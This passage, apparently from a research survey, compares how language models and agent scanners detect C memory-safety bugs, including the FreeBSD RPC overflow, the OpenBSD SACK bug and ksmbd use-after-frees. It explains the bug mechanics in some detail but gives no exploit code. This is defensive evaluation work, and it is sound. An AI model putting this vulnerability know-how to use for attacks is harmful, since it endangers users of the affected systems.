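*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The study sorted functions in C, C++ and Java into four groups by length (1 to 29 lines, 30 to 59, 60 to 89, and 90 or more). It drew 100 vulnerable and 100 non-vulnerable functions from each group and gave them to six models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 rose with length. For C, a trend test across the groups gave a probability of about one in 80 million that chance alone would produce such a rise. Recall showed no pattern with the relative position of the faulty lines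 within the function, even among functions whose fix touched lines close together.

Input length is the simplest explanation for why position had no effect within functions but a strong effect within long files. A 90-line C function has about 3,000 characters, less than the smallest file Sovrano and colleagues built. Their models' wrong answers were skewed towards the beginning of the file only at 16,000 characters and above. A model can read 3,000 characters evenly and still neglect the end of a text five or eight times as long.

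The extra lines also differ in content. In the constructed files they were other functions, but in a longer function most of them belong to the same task as the bug, and they declare the buffer, compute the length or free the object. Wu and colleagues suggest that this richer context outweighs the added complexity. They compared different functions with different bugs, so they measured whether long functions tend to have bugs that models catch, not whether lengthening a function makes its bug easier to detect.

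The scores may also be a poor measure of detection. The mean F1 for C was 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 that a model would get by flagging every function in a balanced set like this one. Recall in C ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the type of bug, and was lowest for pointer errors such as use-after-free. Together, these figures imply a precision of about 52%, so the models also flagged about three quarters of the harmless functions. A model that flags nearly everything will show no effect of position, because it flags the function wherever the fault is. It would also get a higher F1 on long functions if length alone made it more likely to flag them. Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that F1 mostly tracks how often a model answers "vulnerable" applies here too.

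### Relevant code and unrelated code

*ChainVul* (2026), a benchmark that traces each bug along the chain of code that leads to it, tests whether adding only the code that a bug depends on helps detection. For bugs that need code outside the patched functions, supplying the chain raised F1 by 7.5% to 13.0% compared with showing only the patched code. Bugs that needed no such addition were still easier, with an F1 5.2% to 11.0% higher for nearly all models. *ChainVul* identifies double frees and use-after-frees as types that require following an object from allocation to release over a long path.

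Adding neighbouring functions without that selection helps much less and can lower recall. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, started from 509 known vulnerabilities, most of them in C. They gave four small commercial models each vulnerable function alone, then with the functions it calls (its callees), then with its callers. On functions that could be tested both ways, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54% with callees added, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 88% to 77% with callers added. On C code alone, the largest losses were 25 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 11 for GPT-5 Mini. The extra code also nearly doubled the cost.

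Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had roughly the same recall with the added code as without it. Their recall was already at least 97% on the function alone, so the added code could hardly raise it. They might handle longer inputs better, but the test can't show whether they used the context or flagged everything, because every function in it was vulnerable. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The drop in the two GPT models' recall is ambiguous for the same reason. They may have missed the bug in the larger input, or they may have seen code that made the function look safe.

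The two studies differ mainly in how they chose the extra code. One added callers and callees, many of which have nothing to do with the bug. *ChainVul* added the chain of code that leads to the bug, which can be identified only if the bug is already known. Its gains are therefore an estimate of what perfect selection would bring, and no auditor can select code that well at the start.

### Long C files in 2026

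Heelan tested one C memory bug in inputs of several lengths, and no one seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with a 2026 model. Two studies from 2026 did record the length of the vulnerable C files, but their findings differ somewhat.

In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 scan whole projects at versions with known bugs, covering 108 CVEs from 19 C and C++ projects. Without special guidance, the agent flagged code in the right file for 57 of the CVEs, in the right function for 22, and within five lines of the actual fix for 11.

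In files of 5,000 lines or more, the agent had 1 hit among 21 CVEs. If that count is for hits in the right function, as the surrounding results suggest, it hit 21 of the other 87 CVEs, or 24%, against 5% in the longest files. Kawakoya and colleagues also gave the agent two guides drawn from past bugs, one for ranking which functions to read first and one listing suspicious structures. The guides raised the number of hits in the right function from 22 to 35 across all files. In files of 1,500 to 4,999 lines, the share of CVEs with a finding that at least partly matched the real cause rose by 15 percentage points. In the longest files, the number of hits fell from 1 to 0.

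This is the most direct sign that very long C files are still hard for a fairly recent model, but it is rough. The 108 CVEs come from only 51 fix commits, and the agent scanned each commit once per setting, so the 21 cases in the longest files may come from only a few runs. The agent also chose what to read, so a low count could mean that it read a long file and missed the bug, or that it spent its effort elsewhere and read only part of the file.

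*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) removed part of that doubt by giving each model the right file. It used six public, patched bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic. Three models each had three tries per bug and could use tools to search and read the source. Only GPT-5.5 was recent. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 ran under the model identifier of Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, and Kimi K2 was also a 2025 version.

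| Bug | Lines in the assigned file or files | Found by GPT-5.5 | Found by all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux futex, use-after-free | 518 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FFmpeg H.264, out-of-bounds write | 2,844 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FreeBSD remote-call authentication, stack overflow | 2,946 (two files) | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| FFmpeg MPEG-TS, stack overflow | 3,684 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FFmpeg MPEG-TS, use-after-free | 3,684 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
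| OpenBSD TCP, invalid range | 4,461 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Success did not follow length. No model found the bug in the shortest file, which depends on how code elsewhere in the kernel interprets a pair of flags. The bug that models found most often is in nearly 3,000 lines, but everything needed to see it is close together: a copy of a length that the sender controls into a buffer of fixed size. Two of the bugs are in the same FFmpeg file, so length cannot explain why GPT-5.5 found one of them in two of three tries and never found the other when that was the assigned target. (It did report the other once, while working on the first.)

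Three tries per bug give only very coarse measurements. Three successes in three tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and zero successes with a rate as high as 71%. The six bugs also differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a moderate effect of input length.

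## Searching a whole file compared with being shown the function

Recognising a bug in a function that someone has singled out is easier than finding the same bug in a file of several thousand lines. The model then knows where to look and has a hint that something there is wrong, and that person may also name the kind of mistake. A model given the whole file has to choose among many places that look dangerous, most of which are fine.

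This difference was central to a public argument in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and credited it with finding bugs that had gone undetected for decades in carefully reviewed operating systems. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise two of these bugs. Another company, Semgrep, replied that even leading models could not find them without very revealing hints.

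### The two bugs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude search for bugs. Claude first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to test their suspicions. A final agent filtered the reports. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Anthropic made about a thousand runs for under $20,000. The run that found the bug described below cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

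The simpler bug, CVE-2026-4747, was in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, in the code that authenticates requests to its network file server (NFS). To check a signature, a function rebuilt the header of the incoming request in a 128-byte buffer. The fixed fields took up 32 bytes, which left 96. The function then copied in a credential whose length the sender set, without checking that it would fit. The developer markj (2026) gives the maximum length as 400 bytes in *rpcsec_gss*, so the copy could run 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The fix adds the missing check. FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on 26 March and credited Carlini "using Claude". The toy function `copy_name` has the same mistake, but here the 400-byte limit is set elsewhere in the code.

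The OpenBSD bug was 27 years old and much less obvious. It involves selective acknowledgement (SACK), a TCP feature that lets a receiver report which ranges of bytes have arrived. The sender's kernel keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. For each reported range, the kernel shrinks or deletes the holes that the range covers and sometimes appends a new one. The old code checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start. With the patch from OpenBSD (2026), the kernel ignores any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte.

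The missing check is usually harmless, because acknowledging some bytes twice changes nothing. But TCP sequence numbers wrap around, and the kernel can compare two of them correctly only if they are fairly close together. If the start is far outside the expected range, the comparisons can contradict each other. The kernel may then delete the only hole and still try to attach a new hole to it, which writes through a null pointer and crashes the kernel. The patch now tests this pointer, which a comment in the old code described as "not NULL".

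To explain this bug, one therefore has to notice the missing lower bound, the faulty comparison after wraparound and the null pointer, and see how they combine. In the FreeBSD bug, the buffer and the copy are a few lines apart. Both projects released their fixes in late March 2026, so the models that AISLE and Semgrep tested in April had almost certainly not seen the fixes in training.

### AISLE's test on isolated functions

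Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this field comes from systems that use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, not from any one model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose business is such a system, so this is also a case for the company's product.

Fort gave eight models the vulnerable FreeBSD function in a single call, without tools, and told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the packet. All eight reported the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, also calculated that 96 bytes were left in the buffer.

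Fort graded the OpenBSD answers from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model in the same family, explained the whole chain, and its proposed fix was essentially the real one. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial explanation. Gemma 4 31B traced the null pointer but missed the other two parts. DeepSeek R1 considered wraparound but dismissed it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Each grade is based on one call, so the exact ranking means little.

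The prompt also helped the models with the OpenBSD bug by advising them to consider wraparound. Fort acknowledges that such hints make the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided scan, but adds that a well-designed scanner would produce this kind of context itself. That is plausible for FreeBSD, where a scanner can trace the length back to the network packet, but less convincing for OpenBSD. A scanner that didn't know about the bug would have to suggest wraparound for every function that compares sequence numbers, which would produce many false alarms.

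The number of false alarms became clearer two days after publication. Chase Brower, a reader, had shown GPT-OSS-20b the fixed FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested most of the models on both versions, usually three times each. Every run flagged the vulnerable version. GPT-OSS-120b cleared the fixed version in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never cleared it, and neither did Gemma 4 31B in its only run. In total, 13 of 19 runs flagged the fixed function. The most common false claim was that a negative length could get past the new check, but the length is unsigned and can't be negative.

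Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same weakness in much stronger models. GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of patched functions. The eight out of eight result may therefore partly reflect a tendency to flag any copy of network data into a fixed buffer. Fort takes the result as further evidence that the system around the model matters, because something has to remove the false reports. That's true, but it also means that recognising the bug in a selected function was only a small part of the work.

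### Semgrep's test with whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three flagship models and two from open-source developers on the same two bugs, with eight runs per model at each level of help. At the lowest level, the model got the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. At the next level, it got only the vulnerable function.

Semgrep also had commercial interests in the outcome. It sells a code scanner and is building products that give language models access to its own analysis engine. It had also received a grant from OpenAI. Semgrep's *Shift Right?* reports that the company had early access to Mythos Preview and that its researchers were very impressed.

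The table shows the number of successful runs out of eight. For whole files, the first number counts runs in which the model's main finding was in the right function. The number in brackets counts additional runs in which the model named that function only as a lesser finding or after a wrong first answer. For single functions, a run counts if the model reported the FreeBSD overflow, or at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD bug, and didn't then call the code safe. Semgrep's totals differ from its run-by-run records by one run in a few places, and the table uses the records.

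| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (+7) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 (+2) | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | 0 (+1) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 (+1) | 7 | 1 (+7) | 8 |

Across the five models, 2 of 40 whole-file runs reported the FreeBSD bug as their main finding, while 34 of 40 runs reported it when the model saw only the vulnerable function. For the OpenBSD bug, the counts were 1 and 28. The vulnerable OpenBSD function is 179 lines of a 4,461-line file, so showing only that function removes 96% of the code. The model also no longer has to choose which function to examine, and for FreeBSD that choice was most of the difficulty.

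Semgrep says that models reliably find a bug when given the highest level of help, a precise description of how the bug works, but it gives no scores for this level. It also says that AISLE's test gave this level of help. That is fair for the OpenBSD prompt, which pointed to wraparound, but exaggerated for FreeBSD, where the prompt gave the source of the length and the models still had to notice that nothing limited it.

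Semgrep's summary that no model found either bug without very revealing hints is too strong for its own data. GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function as its main finding in two whole-file runs. Opus 4.6 reached it in seven, each time after starting with something else. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight of its whole-file runs. Whether a later mention counts depends on how the answer is used, since someone who reads only the first item would miss the bug, while a system that checks every item could still catch it.

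The run-by-run records also show that the wraparound was the hard part of the OpenBSD bug. When models were shown only the function, most runs found the missing lower bound and the null pointer, which are the two places the official patch changes. Only 4 of 40 runs explained the wraparound, and one of those concluded that the code was safe. Without the wraparound, the other two flaws don't cause a crash. AISLE's prompt, by contrast, had mentioned the wraparound.

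The FreeBSD grades are less reliable. Semgrep gave its middle grade to answers that described a "bypass" through rounding up the length. But the vulnerable function, as printed in clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, has no limit to bypass. It only tests for a length of zero, and the rounding happens after the copy. Either those answers misdescribed the bug or the models were reading a different version of the code. None of the 80 FreeBSD runs got the top grade, which required the real size of the overflow, although GPT-OSS-20b had worked that out in AISLE's test. Semgrep also didn't test the patched functions, so some of its function-only scores may come from models that flag almost anything.

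Vidoc Security got further with two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports reproducing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD cases, although it calls its results on Anthropic's public examples mixed overall. Vidoc's workflow split the code into chunks for review, a set-up somewhere between Semgrep's two.

### Scanning every file

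By then, AISLE had tried searching for bugs without first picking out a function by hand. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, and a second model call lists possible bugs. Several rounds of review then discard the doubtful ones, using text searches across the whole project. The scanner doesn't run the code.

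Fort first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD bug, with six models and three runs each. It reported the bug in 13 of 18 runs. On the patched file, it correctly did not report the bug in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the fixed function every time in the earlier test, now passed it every time, probably because of the review rounds. GPT-5.4 found the bug in three of three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. This comparison uses few runs, and the prompts differed. The scanner's prompts were written for C memory errors, while Semgrep's was deliberately naive.

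The clean result on patched code covers only this bug, because other false reports about the file did not count against the model. Fort also tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier, and it reliably detected only a handful. There is no test on the OpenBSD SACK bug, the harder of the two.

The scanner then searched FreeBSD's whole kernel source, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours, without being told where to look. All the experiments together, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100. Hundreds of FreeBSD reports passed the automatic review. Fort's team sorted them by confidence and used coding assistants to help examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one by the time the post appeared. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were wrong, so the precision is unknown even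 for the highest-ranked reports.

clearbluejar, a security trainer who sells courses on building such systems, read all the reports from a smaller scan in June 2026. The scan covered about 50 files of FreeBSD's remote-call code, or 20,000 lines, using AISLE's scanner with two open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner listed 157 candidates and kept 30. Exactly one of the 30 was a real defect, and it wasn't CVE-2026-4747. The model had looked at the vulnerable function and described a length check that doesn't exist. With GPT-OSS-20b, the known bug reached the review stage, where one vote out of three called it valid, and the scanner dropped it.

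These misses were mostly due to chance. In 17 further runs on the vulnerable file, Gemma found the bug every time, and repeated reviews upheld the GPT-OSS report 11 times out of 14. So a scan that reads each file once can easily miss a bug that the same model usually finds, and a single run is weak evidence of a model's ability, whether or not it finds the bug.

The false reports were harder to eliminate. clearbluejar added a stage that uses the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which cut Gemma's 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS's 21 to 4. When clearbluejar tested the stage separately on the known bug, it kept the bug in all five runs. The post doesn't say whether the one real defect among Gemma's 30 reports was among the 5 that remained, and it says a person still has to check the remaining reports.

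### Models with the right file and the wrong bug

David and Gervais gave models the right file for each of six bugs, including the FreeBSD and OpenBSD ones. The models succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. Four of those successes were on the FreeBSD overflow and none were on the OpenBSD bug, which was also the harder of the two in the AISLE and Semgrep tests.

The models usually reported something, and they submitted 53 candidate bugs in all. They usually failed because they settled early on something else in the file that looked plausible. On OpenBSD, for example, they reported problems with TCP's urgent data or packet reassembly. In the video decoder, where a marker value could collide with a real slice number, they questioned the size of an allocation. Kimi K2 submitted the most candidates, 21, and none matched. A second model call reviewed every candidate, but it sometimes confirmed wrong ones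 and could reject one that resembled the right answer. David and Gervais therefore compared each report with the public patch by hand.

This supports Semgrep's point that choosing among suspicious places in a file is a large part of the difficulty. But a candidate that didn't match the known bug may still be a real bug, because candidates were manually checked only for that match. The test also had no clean files, so it gives no false positive rate.

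The effort was also much smaller than Anthropic's. The 54 attempts cost about $152, or less than $3 each, with a limit of 15 minutes for each search or review stage. Anthropic made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost up to $20 each on average. It isn't known how many of those runs worked on the file with the SACK bug, so zero out of nine can't be compared with a success rate for Mythos Preview. AISLE, Semgrep, and David and Gervais didn't test Mythos Preview on these bugs. Anthropic did compare its own models on equal terms, running each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity tiers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the mildest tier 150 to 175 times and the next about 100 times. That suggests a real gap between the models, but the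 test measures the crashes an agent can cause, not whether it can find a particular bug in a file.

### Choosing candidates by pattern and ordering them with a model

De Wachter and colleagues, at the security firms Cyrex and Deus Rex, hardly use the model for searching. Simple programs pick out candidate functions. Some look through a project's history for fixes that added a check in one place but left a similar place unprotected. Others look for risky patterns in the current code, such as a fixed-size buffer filled using a length taken from input. Intern-Decision-4B, the small model that could barely tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions, then answers two questions about each candidate, whether it handles untrusted data and whether it has the suspected flaw. Its scores determine the order in which reviewers read the candidates.

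To measure recall, they drew 75 public memory-safety CVEs at random from projects in which they had found nothing themselves. They restored each project to its state just before the fix and ran the same search. The function changed by the fix was in the top 25 of its project's list for 16 of the 75 CVEs (21%, 95% interval 12% to 31%). Ordering the same lists at random would have put an average of 11.1 there.

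Nearly all the missed CVEs were lost before the model scored anything. The pattern detectors flagged the right function for only 29 CVEs, and a cap on the number of candidates per project removed 11 of those. The model scored the remaining 18 and placed 16 in the top 25. The detectors did best on out-of-bounds writes, which they were designed to find, flagging 18 of 41, compared with 7 of 19 out-of-bounds reads and only 2 of 8 use-after-frees.

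Sixteen out of 18 is less impressive than it looks because the lists were short. The median list had 60 functions, so reading 25 in any order would cover a good part of it. Given a random average of 11.1, chance alone would produce 16 or more about once in 80 tries at most, so the ordering did help. In the top 10, the result was 9 against a random average of 7.0, a difference that could easily be luck.

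The advantage appears much larger in De Wachter and colleagues' own bug-hunting campaign. They took the 51 candidate lists that contained at least one confirmed finding, 44,121 entries in all. The model's order put 24 confirmed findings in the top 10 of their lists, compared with 3.2 expected from random order, a ratio of 7.5 (95% interval 4.3 to 14.1). Sorting by the number of risky spots in each function put 6 in the top 10.

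They call the 7.5 an upper bound because reviewers had read these lists from the top, in the model's order. A reviewer would almost never have reached a real bug at position 600, so it would not have been confirmed and could not count against the ranking. The lists were also in the sample only because reviewers had found something in them. One sign of this bias is that rejected candidates ranked slightly higher on average than confirmed ones, which would be expected if both ranks mainly reflect how far down the reviewers got. Part of the gap between the 7.5 and the 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold gain on the 75 CVEs may be real, since these lists averaged over 800 entries and a good order saves more work on a long list. But the smaller gain is the safer estimate, because the CVE labels came from public fixes and did not depend on what reviewers had chosen to read.

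Even when a model ranks candidate functions usefully, reviewers still have many to read. In a separate evaluation that assumed one real bug per 200 candidates, two or three of the top 25 functions (about 9%) had real bugs. That is about 18 times the base rate, although the labels again came largely from candidates the model had ranked highly.

The campaign covered more than 4,000 projects and confirmed 187 memory-safety findings. For each one, a small test program made the code crash under a sanitizer, the crash recurred in a hardened build, and a reviewer accepted the finding. Unlike the 75 CVEs, these findings show that the method can find bugs the researchers did not already know about. Recall can't be calculated, however, because nobody knows how many bugs the projects contain. A crash in a test program also doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the faulty code through the real program.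 The severity ratings, 160 of them high or critical, assume the worst case.

The 187 findings also took more than a small model, since stronger coding agents and human reviewers decided which candidates were real. De Wachter and colleagues did not record what that review cost. They haven't named the affected projects because they are still reporting the bugs to maintainers, so outsiders can't yet check the findings. Results depended heavily on the choice of projects. In projects mostly outside Google's public fuzzing service, reviewers kept 20% of the high-scoring candidates after a first look, compared with 4% to 12% in earlier rounds on the most widely used software. Mature code that fuzzers had already tested heavily, such as cryptography and font libraries, yielded nothing.

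## Lifetime, accounting and concurrency errors

Lifetime, accounting and locking errors, which break rules that several functions or threads share, are very common in the Linux kernel. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, ranked the kernel CVEs published in June 2026 by type. Use-after-free came first and memory leaks third, ahead of out-of-bounds reads and writes. Improper locking, expired pointers and race conditions were also in the top ten.

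Tests of AI systems cover a different mix of bugs. Only 8 of the 75 CVEs in the recall test by De Wachter and colleagues were use-after-frees. Their detectors flagged 2 of the 8, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. The set contains only memory-safety CVEs, and the harness looks for unsafe memory accesses, buffer sizes and length calculations, so the result doesn't cover deadlocks or leaked references.

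Lists of vulnerabilities found in real software are similarly lopsided. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that had found 203 vulnerabilities in open-source software by March 2026, all of which developers confirmed and fixed. The most common types include out-of-bounds writes and reads, integer overflows, endless loops and path traversal. Lifetime errors and races are not among the common types listed, although the rarer finds may include some.

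### Two bugs in a file server

The two bugs in Heelan's test of o3 show what a shared rule looks like in real code. Both are in ksmbd, the kernel's SMB file server. When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session with a pointer to a record of the user. Many later requests read that record, for example to check whether the user is a guest. In SMB 3.0 and later, a client can bind several connections to the same session, so two kernel threads can work for that session at the same time.

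CVE-2025-37778, which Heelan found by hand, is a use-after-free bug in the login code. If a client with a valid session logs in again, the code frees the old user record before it processes the new login. This is unsafe because some paths through the login code return without installing a new record, and other code can still follow the session's pointer into the freed memory.

Heelan's first proposed fix added one line that set the pointer to NULL right after the free. This is a common habit in C, and it removes the stale pointer that a failed login would otherwise leave behind. But CVE-2025-37899, the bug that o3 reported, shows that it isn't enough. That bug is in the code for logging off, which already had the extra line:

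```c
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

Before it gets here, the logoff code waits for other requests to finish, but only those on its own connection. A thread serving a second connection may still be in the middle of a request. One possible order of events is:

| Step | Thread handling the logoff on connection 1 | Thread handling a request on connection 2 |
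|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Looks up the session and raises its reference count |
| 2 | Waits until connection 1 has no other requests | Continues its request |
| 3 | Frees the user record | |
| 4 | | Reads the user record, which is now freed memory |
| 5 | Sets the pointer to NULL | |

Freeing the record and clearing the pointer are separate steps, and the second thread can read the pointer between them. It can also read the pointer before step 3 and use the address after step 5, so clearing the pointer makes no difference. If it reads the pointer after step 5, it gets NULL, and dereferencing NULL in the kernel still causes a crash.

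The session's reference count doesn't help either. It keeps the session in memory while the second thread works, but the user record has no count of its own. A correct fix must ensure that no other thread can still be using the record when the code frees it. For example, the record could have its own reference count, or the logoff code could wait for every connection bound to the session.

Heelan realised this only when he read o3's report about the logoff code, even though he had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug. He then reread o3's reports on the login bug. Some made the same mistake as his own fix, while others explained that a second connection defeats that fix. In theory, o3 would have helped him write a better fix. But he adds that he might not have read every report closely enough to notice, because so many were false.

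o3 had to combine facts from different functions to explain the logoff bug: that a second connection can join a session, that a request protects the session but not the user record, and that logoff waits for only one connection. A reader of Heelan's post correctly objected that the new bug closely resembles the one Heelan was testing with, and the prompt also asked specifically for use-after-frees. The result is therefore good evidence that o3 could sometimes follow a lifetime rule across threads when asked about lifetimes, but much weaker evidence that it can find races in an open-ended audit.

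### Results by type of error in the kernel

Xue and colleagues made the broadest comparison across bug types. They took 100 of the kernel CVEs from June 2026, ten from each of the ten most common classes, and ran Claude Code on them with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each run the agent followed one of 37 public "skills" (instruction files) for finding vulnerabilities, for a total of 14,800 runs.

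The agent could read the whole pre-fix kernel source, but not its change history. It also received the paths of the files that the fix later changed, which is a large hint in a codebase of this size. A run counted as fully correct if it correctly named the class of error, the function and the responsible statement. Of all runs, 11.1% were fully correct, and 71% got none of the three right.

| Class | Fully correct runs |
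|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 39.5% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 29.2% |
| Null pointer dereference | 14.5% |
| Use-after-free | 11.6% |
| Memory leak, expired pointer, race condition, improper locking, uninitialised resource, reachable assertion | under 5% each |

Results were worst for locking errors, where only 8.7% of runs named the right function and 1.8% also named the right statement. For out-of-bounds writes, the figures were 66.3% and 62.2%. Xue and colleagues say the difference arises because, in a bounds error, a reader can often compare the index or length directly with the size of the buffer a few lines away.

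The table covers 14,800 runs but only ten bugs per class, so its rates are imprecise. A single bug found in every run would raise its class to 10%, so the 11.6% for use-after-frees could come from one or two easy bugs. The gap between bounds errors and the other classes is probably too wide to be an accident of which bugs were sampled, but the order of the classes below 5% means very little.

The classes also overlap. "Expired pointer dereference" includes use-after-free, and many races end in a use-after-free. Of the runs that found the right function and statement, 39.4% named the wrong class, and some of those may have described the bug reasonably well. Labels in public databases can also be odd. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-43074* lists that bug as a failure to release memory but describes an object that one thread frees while another is using it. Better labels might raise the low figures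 somewhat, but they would do little for locking errors, where more than nine runs in ten never named the right function.

Xue and colleagues had a model assign one main cause to each failed run, and human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the assignments in a sample of 374. The most common cause, at 29.3%, was that the agent had access to the relevant code but never properly analysed it. In another 11.7%, the agent found the relevant pieces of code but did not connect them. In one such run, it read both the code that handles a timeout and the code that frees a buffer, but missed the use-after-free because it didn't consider that the hardware could still own the buffer at that moment.

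Accuracy also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was fully correct in 20.2% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 12.8%, and the two older models in less than 6% each. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro version tested dates from August 2026, two months after the CVEs came out, so its training data may have included some of the fixes. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview. After Xue and colleagues used the failures to revise the five best skills, the share of fully correct runs on 100 other kernel bugs rose from 6.1% to only 11.2%.

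Accounting errors have the least evidence. The kernel charges memory to groups of processes to enforce limits, and it must remove each charge exactly once when the memory is freed. There seems to be no controlled test of whether models detect a wrong charge. The closest evidence is the memory leak class here, which has ten CVEs and fewer than 5% of runs fully correct. Finding either kind of error requires checking that every path out of a function, including rare failure paths, restores the balance. Rule-based tools such as DrvHorn do this for reference counts in drivers.

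### Declaring a function safe too early

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest why models miss lifetime errors. They treat memory safety as a list of obligations. Each dereference, read, write or free is safe only under some condition, for example that the pointer is not null, the length fits, or nothing has released the object yet, and an analyst has to show that the condition holds. According to Zhao and colleagues, a language model tends to treat an obligation as met as soon as it can state a plausible reason, even if the reason doesn't establish the condition.

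One example is CVE-2021-3640, a use-after-free in the kernel's Bluetooth code. A function locks a socket, calls another function to send a message and then unlocks the socket. The socket can become invalid while the message is being copied from the user's memory, so the unlock may touch an object that no longer exists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the function safe in all three runs, both by itself and as the model behind the agents Codex and Claude Code. Its explanation each time was essentially that unlocking a socket does not free it. This is true, but the socket can become invalid during the call before the unlock. The fix copies the message before the function takes the lock.

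Zhao and colleagues then tested 801 C and C++ functions, 403 of them vulnerable, from five classes of error. Each question concerned one named class. The agents could search the project's whole repository, while the model alone saw only the function. Every set-up used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the recall of each set-up. The last column gives the recall of LeanGuard, their own system, when built on each of the three set-ups, in the same order.

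| Class | Vulnerable functions | Model alone | Codex | Claude Code | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference | 76 | 68% | 71% | 68% | 86%, 82%, 81% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 130 | 74% | 67% | 64% | 78%, 85%, 85% |
| Buffer overflow | 62 | 58% | 54% | 57% | 67%, 60%, 65% |
| Use-after-free | 82 | 22% | 32% | 43% | 39%, 49%, 55% |
| Double free | 53 | 30% | 23% | 21% | 55%, 38%, 42% |

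The figures for out-of-bounds reads and double frees come from single runs, and the others are averages of three.

Recall was lowest for double frees and use-after-frees, the two classes that depend on the order of events. The agents reported very few of these errors, but their reports were rarely wrong. On the double frees, Claude Code flagged 12 of 109 functions, 11 of them correctly, and missed 42 vulnerable ones. In its best run on the use-after-frees, Codex flagged 28 of 183 functions, 26 of them correctly, and missed 56.

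Zhao and colleagues conclude that more context does not solve the problem, because agents with access to a whole repository still lean towards calling code safe. In their results, however, the agents did better than the model alone on use-after-frees, probably because they could look up other functions, and worse on double frees and out-of-bounds reads. Repository access clearly didn't remove the bias, but these results don't show that it caused the bias.

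Other models report errors that aren't there, as GPT-5.2 often did on patched functions. Codex and Claude Code had their worst recall on double frees, but Wang and colleagues' models did best on that class. Whether a model misses or over-reports lifetime errors seems to depend on the model, the question and the sample.

LeanGuard limits what the model may decide. A parser first lists every dangerous operation in the function and everything that might protect it. The model can propose changes to this list, but it can't add a protection that isn't in the source or delete the most suspicious entries. A program then pairs each operation with the protections that cover it, and Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms which obligations those protections satisfy. An obligation left open isn't necessarily a bug, because the missing protection may be in another function, so a last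 step weighs the open obligations against the model's verdict.

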